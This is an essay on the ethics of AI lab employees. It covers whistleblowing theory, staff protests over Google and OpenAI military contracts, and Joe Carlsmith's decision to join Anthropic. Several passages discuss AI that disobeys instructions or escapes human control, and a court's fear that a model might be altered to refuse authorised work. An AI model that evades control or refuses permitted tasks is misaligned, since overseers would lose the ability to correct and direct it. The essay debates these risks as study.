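Professional codes allow engineers to defer to managers on safety less than Boisjoly did. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", even if she can't prove that she is right. Boisjoly had told his employer, and NASA was the client, so under this rule he should probably have made sure NASA knew that he still objected.

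The code doesn't specify which other authorities are appropriate, and it also requires engineers to protect confidential information unless the law or the code allows disclosure. In 1982 the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had complained of waste on a defence contract. It decided that he had a right, but not a duty, to take his complaint beyond his employer, because the case did not involve public safety.

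AI staff are more likely to come under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals. It requires them to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says they may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reporting can do harm. Few people at a frontier lab need a licence to work, so a professional body has little power over someone who ignores its code. An employee can still cite the code to her manager, who may find it harder to dismiss than her personal opinion.

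### De George and Davis on whistleblowing

A whistleblower tries to stop wrongdoing in her own organisation by passing on information about it to someone she isn't authorised to contact. This is roughly the definition in *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press). Philosophers disagree about when she has a duty to blow the whistle.

Richard De George, a business ethicist, bases the duty to blow the whistle on preventing serious harm. Kenyon lists De George's conditions in *Repercussions and responsibility*. An employee may blow the whistle if her organisation threatens serious harm to the public, she has told her superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective, and she has tried the other internal channels as far as is reasonable and safe. She must do so if she also has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will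 prevent much of the harm at a reasonable risk to herself.

Michael Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He argues that an employee must report a wrong if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, learned of the wrong through her work there, and believes that her work contributes to it and that it will probably continue unless she reports it. Her beliefs must be justified and true. She need not expect to prevent any harm, because the purpose of reporting is to stop taking part in the wrong.

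If Boisjoly had thought of telephoning Aldrich the night before the launch, De George's theory would have allowed him to do it, because lives were at risk, his superiors had refused to listen and there was no time to try anyone else. It is less clear that the theory would have required him to call, because he couldn't quantify the danger and NASA's engineers, though hardly impartial, had seen his evidence without being convinced. On Davis's theory, whether he had to call depends on whether he believed that Thiokol was doing wrong. He said afterwards that the managers had made a very tough decision that he disagreed with. If he regarded it as an honest mistake, Davis's conditions did not require him to call.

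The theories differ more clearly over what Boisjoly did after the accident. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, uses Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission as his test case. The crew were already dead, so testifying could not prevent the harm Boisjoly had warned about. The wrong that remained was a false record of how the launch had happened, and Davis thinks we can call this a serious harm only if we stretch "harm" to cover any wrong. If so, Boisjoly had no duty to come forward under De George's theory, but he did under Davis's, because his silence would have helped his company mislead the inquiry.

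Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends De George's approach and argues that Davis misreads the Challenger case. One could reply to Davis that NASA intended to fly the shuttle again, so a false record could have led to another disaster. This is plausible, but it makes Boisjoly's duty depend on NASA's plans. If NASA had already scrapped the shuttle, he would still have had good reason to tell the Commission the truth, and Davis explains this better.

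De George's theory handles people who are not involved better than Davis's does. Morton Thiokol also sold table salt. Suppose a clerk in that business had found Boisjoly's charts on a photocopier and could have stopped the launch with one call. On Davis's theory she would have had no duty to call, because she had no part in making the boosters. This can't be right, although an ordinary duty to save lives would also explain why she should call. Kline adds that Davis cannot explain why governments encourage and protect whistleblowers even when the disclosures may cost a company money and jobs. Governments do this mainly to protect the public, and much less to keep employees' consciences clear.

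It seems best to accept both reasons for speaking out. A safety tester at a frontier lab might have a duty to speak out because her warning could stop a dangerous release, or because the lab is using her name to reassure the public about results she knows are bad. In the second case, she should correct the record even if doing so won't stop the release.

Kenyon objects that both theories treat all whistleblowers alike, although some have far more to lose, and proposes that people in a stronger position should have a stronger duty. A senior researcher with savings and several job offers would then have less excuse for silence than a junior colleague with neither. De George's condition about reasonable risk already accounts for some of these differences. Under that condition, a law that protects whistleblowers from retaliation can also oblige some people to speak who were previously only permitted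 to, because it reduces their risk.

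## Military AI contracts at Google and OpenAI: staff who oppose their leaders' decisions

Boisjoly disagreed with his managers about whether a rubber seal would hold in the cold, and he had examined the seals himself. Staff at Google and OpenAI have disagreed with their leaders about whether to sell AI to the US military. Knowing how a model works helps less with that question than examining the seals helped with Boisjoly's. The customer is also an elected government.

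### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones. The programme was meant to improve the targeting of air strikes against Islamic State, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Google had tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, but journalists revealed it in March 2018.

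Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and stop taking military work, and almost a dozen resigned. According to Gizmodo (2018), these were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Executives had described the contract as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

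Google then published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work from Google. The staff had changed Google's conduct for several years but had much less effect on the Pentagon.

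### The dispute of 2026

By early 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's models already ran on the department's classified networks. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the new terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but that current models were too unreliable to power them.

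The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply chain risk (Axios, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, 2026). Courts have since disagreed about the label. A California judge called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different rule, by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

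OpenAI signed an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told all staff about the negotiations in a memo late the previous evening, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract, which lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that it would also run software to block forbidden uses. Charlie Bullock, a legal scholar, pointed out that the department can change its own policy at any time. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the additional restrictions "window dressing", according to Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

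Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses as Anthropic. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as writing that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

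Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and on 2 March the company announced stricter language on surveillance. The next day he told a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026) reports him saying that employees might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but that they did not get to weigh in on that.

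Google made a similar agreement that spring. Its contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Bullock also read the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block lawful government uses. About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and later resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an engineer, Sofia Liguori, followed him in October.

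### The case for accepting the decision

Altman wrote that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they have more power than the government. Voters can remove a government whose defence policy they dislike, but not a chief executive or a research engineer. Estlund argued that a fair democratic process can bind people who think its decision is mistaken, and the defence department has a much better claim to that kind of authority than Volkswagen's managers had. The department also needs suppliers it can rely on, because software that might not carry out an order in the middle of a battle is a serious problem for an army. The appeals judges who ruled against Anthropic thought the department had reasonably feared that the company might alter its model, Claude, so that it would not perform authorised security work.

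This is a good argument that the government should decide what its forces do, but it doesn't show that anyone has to supply them. A printer can decline to print recruitment posters without taking control of the army. Amodei conceded that the department makes the military decisions and may choose other contractors, and he offered to help it move to one. Stating conditions before signing a contract is very different from interfering with an operation. The democratic argument is also weaker for surveillance with purchased data, because Congress has failed to prohibit it rather than actively approved it. Altman seems to accept some limit too, since he added that he would be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was okay.

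Leaders may also know more than their staff. OpenAI's executives had negotiated with the officials and read the whole contract, which the company says government rules prevent it from publishing, while most of the staff had seen a few paragraphs. On Raz's test, that is a reason to defer to the executives about what the contract allows. But critics who had seen much less than the executives still found something worth fixing. Over the first weekend they asked whether the department could use the models to analyse location data bought from brokers. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships answered that the company couldn't stop agencies from buying such data, but that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. By Monday OpenAI had agreed a clause that explicitly mentions purchased data.

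Kalinowski's complaint also counts against deferring here. Someone who defers to a leader's judgement assumes that the leader reached it with reasonable care. Estlund required such care even of a democracy, but Altman himself said the decision was rushed.

The last argument for deference is that no company can run if every employee has a veto. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of objecting to a given project. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the lab would hardly ever start anything. This rules out individual vetoes, but an employee who declines to work on a project is not vetoing it, because the company can still give the work to someone who is willing.

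An employee who merely thinks a military contract is unwise has good reason to accept it, just as an engineer might accept working on diesel cars when she would have preferred to build electric ones. If the employee thinks the contract will help the state spy on its citizens, her chief executive's authority gives her much less reason to go along. She might still be wrong, so it makes sense to raise her objection with people who have read the contract before doing anything more drastic.

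### Refusing the task, working less hard and leaving

Refusing a task was simpler in 2018, when Maven was a separate project and an engineer could ask to work on something else. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying the same general-purpose models as everyone else. An engineer can refuse to loosen a safety filter for the army, but work on the model's reasoning can't be divided into military and civilian parts. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the things he had worked to improve might now be used to harm people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that employees who want a union at DeepMind are asking for a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Such a right would protect an engineer who is asked to loosen the filter, but it would help less with work on the model itself. On Lawson's version of the Complicity Principle, someone who knowingly goes on improving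 the model shares responsibility for any wrong the army does with it.

In *OpenAI employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, an engineer urged staff to stay at OpenAI but stop doing good work. The engineer argued that cancelled subscriptions would hardly hurt the company, because most of its money comes from investors who hope its models will replace workers. Skilled staff, however, could change its course by withholding their best efforts. The engineer suggested that they overlook bugs, approve AI-written code without reading it and spend their time on office politics, and said they would easily find other jobs if OpenAI eventually fired them. This would demand less of staff than resigning, while depriving the company of the work it hired them to do.

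Many readers objected that secretly working badly is dishonest, because the employee lets her colleagues believe every day that she is on their side. One commenter held that every contract contains an unstated promise not to use it to harm the other party. If she can no longer keep that promise, she can resign. People who would betray an employer they had come to dislike also give everyone else a reason not to trust them. The post's defenders answered that OpenAI had broken the bargain first, since it had begun as a philanthropic project and was now working for profit and for the military. That may release her from the bargain, but it doesn't entitle her to keep taking her salary while pretending to honour it.

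Some commenters distinguished sabotage from working to rule, in which staff protest by doing only what their contracts require. This needn't involve any lies, and it seems permissible if the employer is doing serious wrong. Pretending to review code is deceptive, and customers might suffer from the bugs. Secret slacking is also a poor form of protest, because the manager will see only a worse engineer and won't learn what the engineer wants changed. Schindler had to conceal his inefficiency because the Nazis might have killed him for it, but OpenAI's staff can say what they are refusing to do and why.

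Another commenter objected that slowing OpenAI down might let Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, win the race. The strength of this version of the race argument depends on whether those companies would do worse. The same commenter thought that neglecting alignment research would be about the worst thing staff could do. This point is more convincing, because a less safe model is dangerous whichever company wins.

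The debate then turned to what employees owe a company with a mission. One side held that employees agree to do certain work for pay, and don't have to pursue whatever the chief executive thinks is in the company's interests. The other side replied that companies such as SpaceX recruit people to a shared vision, so their staff agree to more than a waiter does. But OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which doesn't require staff to defer to Altman. If joining the mission adds to what they owe, it may also give them a reason to oppose him. This reply seems right. However, employees will interpret the mission differently, so it entitles each of them to object and to refuse, but not to redirect the company's work in secret.

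Resigning involves no deception and ends a person's contribution to future models. It also removes an objector, and someone less troubled by the contracts may take the job. Turner's approach has a lot to recommend it, because he spent months arguing for stronger restrictions while he could still influence the decision and resigned after he lost.

### Whether staff have a duty to organise

None of these options gives one employee much chance of changing the contract. The philosopher Stephanie Collins has examined what people owe when only a group can prevent a harm. Suppose a swimmer is drowning and the only boat on the beach is too heavy for one person to launch. No bystander has a duty to launch it alone, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The bystanders could launch it together, but in *Group duties* Collins holds that a collection of people with no shared goals and no way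 of making decisions can't have duties either. It seems to follow that nobody does wrong if they all stand and watch.

Collins avoids this conclusion by giving each person a coordination duty. *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, a commentary on Collins's book, describes this as a duty to respond to what the others do by taking steps towards getting the group to do what is needed, or to express willingness to take such steps. On the beach, each bystander should walk to the boat and call to the rest. The commentary disputes Collins's claim that only groups with a decision procedure can have duties. Igneski, in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, also argues that a loose group can have a duty to prevent a harm if its members know, or should know, that they can do so together. The disagreement makes little difference to an employee. If everyone at a lab privately opposed a contract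 but said nothing, Igneski would say the staff had failed as a group and Collins would say each person had failed separately, but both would want each of them to have spoken up.

Unlike a group of bystanders, a lab's staff already belong to an organisation that can make decisions. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that when a state has duties, its citizens should help it fulfil them. Similarly, if a company ought not to assist mass surveillance, its employees could have a duty to press it to refuse.

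The Maven petition is a good example of what Collins asks people to do. Most signers sacrificed little by signing, each signature showed the others that they weren't alone, and Google gave up the contract. But other companies took over the work. Google's staff could control only what Google did, so "someone else would do it" was as true of Google as of George, the chemist.

In 2026 the letter's organisers tried to solve this problem by recruiting at two companies at once. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. Reece (2026) quotes the next sentence: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This closely resembles Collins's reason for signalling willingness. The letter still failed to stop OpenAI from signing its contract. Almost 400 of the first 450 or so signatories worked at Google, according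 to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, so only about 50 or 60 worked at OpenAI. They also had less than a day between Altman's memo and the contract.

A coordination duty is a duty to try, so the signatories met it. But if staff can't organise in a day, they may need to organise before they know what they will be objecting to. A former employee told Nolan that Google has made this harder since Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A union would be more durable than a letter. In November 2026 two unions asked a UK government body to arrange a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith.

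Staff who reasonably think a contract is right have no duty to campaign against it. A junior engineer who opposes the contract, but whose visa depends on her job, might do enough by privately telling a few colleagues that she would sign a petition against it if they did.

### What scarcity adds

AI staff may be harder to replace than most. Brookings' *Researchers United?* reports an expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Leading researchers could earn $5 million or more a year. Suppose a lab employs 25 such specialists and needs 20 to train its next model. It could still train the model if one of them left, but not if six did. Six departures would matter little to a company that could hire from thousands of equally good applicants.

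Staff may influence their leaders just by being likely to leave. While Anthropic was deciding how to answer the Pentagon, outsiders speculated that some of its employees would resign if it gave in, as Fortune (2026) reported. Defence officials suspected that Amodei's statement was partly aimed at unhappy staff. He had reason to consider the risk of resignations, though this doesn't prove that he would have agreed to the terms if his researchers had been easier to replace.

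This power has limits, and it may be shrinking. Dean is about as hard to replace as anyone at Google, yet Google signed its agreement less than two months after he signed the brief for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and automation had weakened them since 2018. Specialists who are still scarce may therefore have to do more of the objecting. They can't easily say that someone else would do the same work if they refused, and most can afford to lose their jobs.

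Altman's worry about unelected power also applies to the staff, because few people can build the best models. If they all refused military work, they would in effect be deciding what the armed forces could have, though no voter chose them. They would still be free to refuse, because a government's right to decide how to fight doesn't give it a right to anyone's labour. But the more likely their refusal is to succeed, the more they owe the public an explanation of it. They could reasonably refuse to help with surveillance until Congress has voted on it, but it would be harder to defend refusing work in order to choose which wars the country fights.

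## Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic: doing safety work at a lab one thinks dangerous

The staff who protested against military contracts objected to particular uses of their labs' models, but Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, worries about the models themselves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He took the job even though he thinks Anthropic could cause this or play an important part in it, and he thinks everyone who works there should face that possibility.

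Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he came to lead a team studying advanced AI and its risks. Anthropic hired him to help design Claude's character. The company describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in a long document, *Claude’s Constitution*, which it uses in training. Anthropic writes there that the document "directly shapes Claude’s behavior". In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Carlsmith said he had helped write it (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith, 2026).

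Carlsmith's main fear is that somebody will build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, without being able to control it. He thinks no lab has an adequate plan for avoiding this. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have less advanced AIs work out how to control more advanced ones while people struggle to check their work. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. In a wiser world, he says, nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence this way. The only good reason he can see for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway.

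### The net effect of a lab and the effect of a role

One objection to joining Anthropic is that it does more harm than good, and that nobody should work for an organisation like that. Carlsmith rejects both claims. He thinks Anthropic's net effect is probably good, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A lab with leading models can study their dangers directly, publish its findings, set an example for other labs and strengthen calls for regulation. He expects these benefits to outweigh the harm from Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

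Carlsmith admits that it is hard to imagine a world without Anthropic properly, because its staff would all be doing something else, and some might be doing more good. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. This is a large concession, because holding back a dangerous model is one of the most useful things a lab could do and also one of the most expensive.

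His other reply is that he could be right to join even if Anthropic did more harm than good. Thousands of people produce a lab's net effect, and his decision changes only the effect of his role. Someone who prevents the theft of a dangerous model does good even if the lab should never have built it. Carlsmith knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to do so.

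In a footnote he concedes that this is not the usual case. A new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever her organisation already does. Suppose an office manager saves every researcher an hour a week. If the lab has nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, nine-tenths of the time she saves goes into making models more powerful. So anyone who joins a harmful organisation to do good needs a specific reason to think that her work will counteract the harm, and she has to allow for the possibility that she believes this because she wants to.

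Carlsmith raises two reasons why a role might be wrong to take even if it has good effects. Taking part in something so dangerous might be wrong in itself, or it might be a bad policy for everyone who reasons the same way, even if each person's choice looks harmless alone. He doesn't try to settle either question. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as examples of people doing good.

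Carlsmith's intuition about respected colleagues won't persuade critics, because they disagree with him about those same people. A prison doctor would have been a more neutral example. Few of us think a doctor does wrong by treating inmates in an unjustly run prison, even though her work helps the prison run more smoothly. We would think differently if she certified for the guards which prisoners were fit for a beating. So it seems that people may sometimes work for a harmful institution, depending on what work they do there.

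### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Carlsmith accepts a version of the race argument when he says that only the prospect of somebody else building superintelligence could justify building it. That argument applies the older chemist's reasoning about George's job to whole companies. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

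Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay, argues that the incentives may be less destructive than this. He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it falls to 10 per cent. We can see what follows by adding some invented values. Let extinction score 0, a world led by your country 100, a world led by the other country 50, and a shared world 75. Suppose also that each has an even chance of winning if both rush. Your country's expected scores are then:

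| | The other country goes slowly | The other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 68 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

Each country does best to rush if the other rushes and to go slowly if the other goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to desert. The two countries still have to trust each other, but neither gains by cheating.

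A lot depends on how much each side fears the other's victory. Suppose you think a world led by the other country would be as bad as extinction, so it scores 0 and a shared world scores 50. Rushing then scores higher for you whether the other country rushes (25 against 0) or goes slowly (50 against 45). But you would each get 45 if you both went slowly and only 25 if you both rushed, so this is a real prisoner's dilemma.

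*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler model in which nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If your rival pauses, building is worth (1 − p) × W − p × D, which is worse than pausing whenever p is greater than W ÷ (W + D). For example, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and your rival pauses, pausing is better whenever you put the risk above 10 per cent. One reader objected that some leaders may value winning far more than this, because they hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age.

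Neither model covers a rival who will race whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith thinks some of Anthropic's rivals are like this, judging by their stated beliefs and intentions. He therefore rejects the argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want every lab to stop. Following the rule you want everyone to follow makes sense if the others reason as you do and are likely to reach the same decision, but a rival who doesn't believe in the danger will carry on regardless.

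Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, put this more strongly in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit. He would expect progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He compared the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers trying to kill you, and said that trying to kill the tigers wouldn't betray anybody in a prisoner's dilemma.

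This is a good reply to people who think that racing is always a betrayal, but the comparison omits the way a lab can intensify the race. Releasing a better model gives rivals a target to beat and shows investors that there is money to be made, whereas shooting at a tiger doesn't attract more tigers. The race argument supports Anthropic only if its lead reduces the danger by more than its presence adds to it, which every lab is inclined to believe about itself.

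The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes a 2026 report in which Anthropic said that slowing AI development to gain time would probably be good, if it were possible. Carlsmith wants the company to be ready to join an agreement to slow down. He also thinks there may come a time when it should drop out of the race on its own and give its safety research away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

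### Objections to taking the job

Carlsmith gives some weight to the worry that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, in which case it hardly matters how well anyone writes them. But an AI could also do great harm by obeying, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Many cases also fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and the document affects other risks, such as how far Claude will help people who want to seize power. He also thinks he is unusually well suited to this work.

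People who want governments to restrain AI development argue that Carlsmith would do more good outside the labs, since the labs have strong reasons to resist restraint. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks it mainly gives people more time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that work. He also thinks a lab can help the case for restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger.

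One reader of the post thought it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could achieve more by lobbying for an international treaty. Another replied that the two of them disagreed about which arguments were stronger. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, because Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about what else he might do, and he chose not to publish his thinking on that.

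Carlsmith has less to say against the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI. These people may come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and if Anthropic goes wrong, much of the AI safety field goes wrong with it. He accepts that he adds to this problem, but thinks his particular job is better done at Anthropic than elsewhere and that having colleagues who share his concerns has some benefit.

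He took more precautions over his freedom to speak. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that it would have to approve anything he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted. The arrangement seems to have worked at least once, when he argued in the essay on restraint that it would be reasonable to forbid a company to go ahead with AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party certified its safety. Informal pressure is harder to detect, because it can stop people from writing things in the first place.

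Working at Anthropic could also change what he believes. He published many of his views before he joined, so he and others can see whether they shift, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with the company. He doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. That is reasonable, but if he does move closer, he and others will find it hard to tell whether arguments or social pressure changed his mind.

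Carlsmith's shares in the company are another possible source of bias, since an employee who advises against releasing a model may lose money by doing so. He said he would try to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value. Some readers asked why he would take shares at all if his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. He answered that he cared about the money, partly for donations and partly for his own freedom and his family, and that he would accept the shares for now but might give them up later. Others thought, perhaps rightly, that having friends who all believe in the company distorts people's judgement more than shares do, though shares are much easier to give up.

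Finally, when a well-known critic of the AI race joins a lab, people may trust the lab more than they should. Carlsmith wrote the post partly to prevent this. He says he is much more worried about losing control of AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and that he might push harder for regulation than the company does. He also criticises it for secret agreements, since ended, that stopped former staff from disparaging it. He does feel better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, so the endorsement implied by his move is partly accurate, but far more people will hear that he works there than will read his reservations.

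### Whether safety research at labs does net harm

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that researchers who go to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to work on safety should expect to make things worse. The most sweeping of Ellen's four reasons is that safety researchers can't catch up. They are looking for general ways to contain AI models while their colleagues make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. If this is right, their research will fail, but it would fail outside the labs too, so this is an argument against most technical safety research rather than against doing it at a lab in particular.

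The other reasons are specific to the labs. Safety research can help labs build and sell more powerful models. A technique that makes a model follow instructions also makes it more useful to customers, and a warning about a dangerous capability can give other researchers the idea of building it. Competition may also change a job after someone accepts it, because managers can assign her work she never agreed to do and dismiss her if she refuses. Ellen mentions that DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, and that Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. When people work long hours among highly paid colleagues, their judgment may also suffer. Lastly, a lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, which Ellen calls safety-washing.

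Other critics claim more broadly that most of labs' safety work either enables them to keep building larger models or gives them an excuse to. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and it made chatbots marketable. Tests for dangerous capabilities can likewise become targets for engineers who want a more capable model. These critics add that staff may be unable to share useful discoveries outside the company. They would judge a lab by whether it could notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop, and they think no major lab could. They advise engineers to work on policy or at independent research groups instead.

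If safety research speeds up a lab, that is a real drawback, but the research may still do more good than harm. Brakes let people drive faster, and most of us would still rather have them, but the comparison favours the labs too much because we know that car brakes work. The critics' best point is that nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people. Research that solves only the easier problems could persuade a lab to go ahead before anyone has solved the hard one.

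A commenter who disagreed with Ellen thought the labs would probably build superintelligence with or without people who care about safety. If such people stay away, the commenter argued, the labs will hire less skilled people who care less about safety, and the safety-washing will work almost as well. Opinions within an organisation also tend to converge, so a few persuasive colleagues can change what the rest believe. The commenter would even encourage people to take capabilities jobs, because managers find it easier to dismiss a warning from a safety specialist than from one of their own engineers.

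Ellen replied that this should not be treated only as an individual decision. If everyone who cared about safety stopped working for the labs and organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending them, the public would see that these people did not condone the race. Ellen would rather the labs had to make do with less talented people who looked less trustworthy. This is a strong reply to the claim that one person's refusal achieves nothing, but it depends on many people refusing openly, because quietly turning down a job at Anthropic sends no signal to anyone.

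### The case for working inside a lab

Karnofsky told Wiblin that only a competitive company can reduce the risk in certain ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can gain such a reputation for responsibility that talented people prefer to work there, which puts pressure on other labs to improve. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use.

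Karnofsky's hopes for measures that demand little of AI companies come partly from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners had long tried to persuade people to become vegan. They had more success when they asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, which cost the companies little. He estimated that companies had kept perhaps half or more of the pledges. He sees a long list of similar things that AI companies could do without losing the race. He accepts that these would improve the situation without making it good, and says that only government policy could bring the risk to a low level. In the 80,000 Hours recording *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he adds that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development.

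The comparison with eggs supports Karnofsky only up to a point. Campaigners could press the egg buyers without joining them. They also knew that hens are better off without cages, whereas a lab can adopt an easy safety measure that later turns out not to work. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a large financial stake in the company, as he points out. He says this is one reason he works there, since no independent organisation could present him as neutral. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should do the same.

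80,000 Hours is more cautious. Its current advice, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised in August 2024 with small changes since), is that "it's complicated". The revision says that some roles at the labs have a high potential to reduce risk, whereas the original version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that many did. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events in the year between the two versions had made them more concerned about working for these companies.

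According to 80,000 Hours, some jobs in safety research, security and policy at the labs are probably among the most valuable anywhere, and can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. But it thinks most jobs at a lab, from designing larger models to sales and recruitment, mainly make the company more successful and bring dangerous AI closer. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them. It accepts that safety research can speed up AI development, but guesses that much of it still reduces risk on balance, and notes that experts disagree a lot about this.

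80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work, as it does in its general career advice. The labs are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably means more work gets done, and anyone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate. For people who do join, 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, saving enough money to leave, and checking repeatedly whether the job still serves the purpose they took it for.

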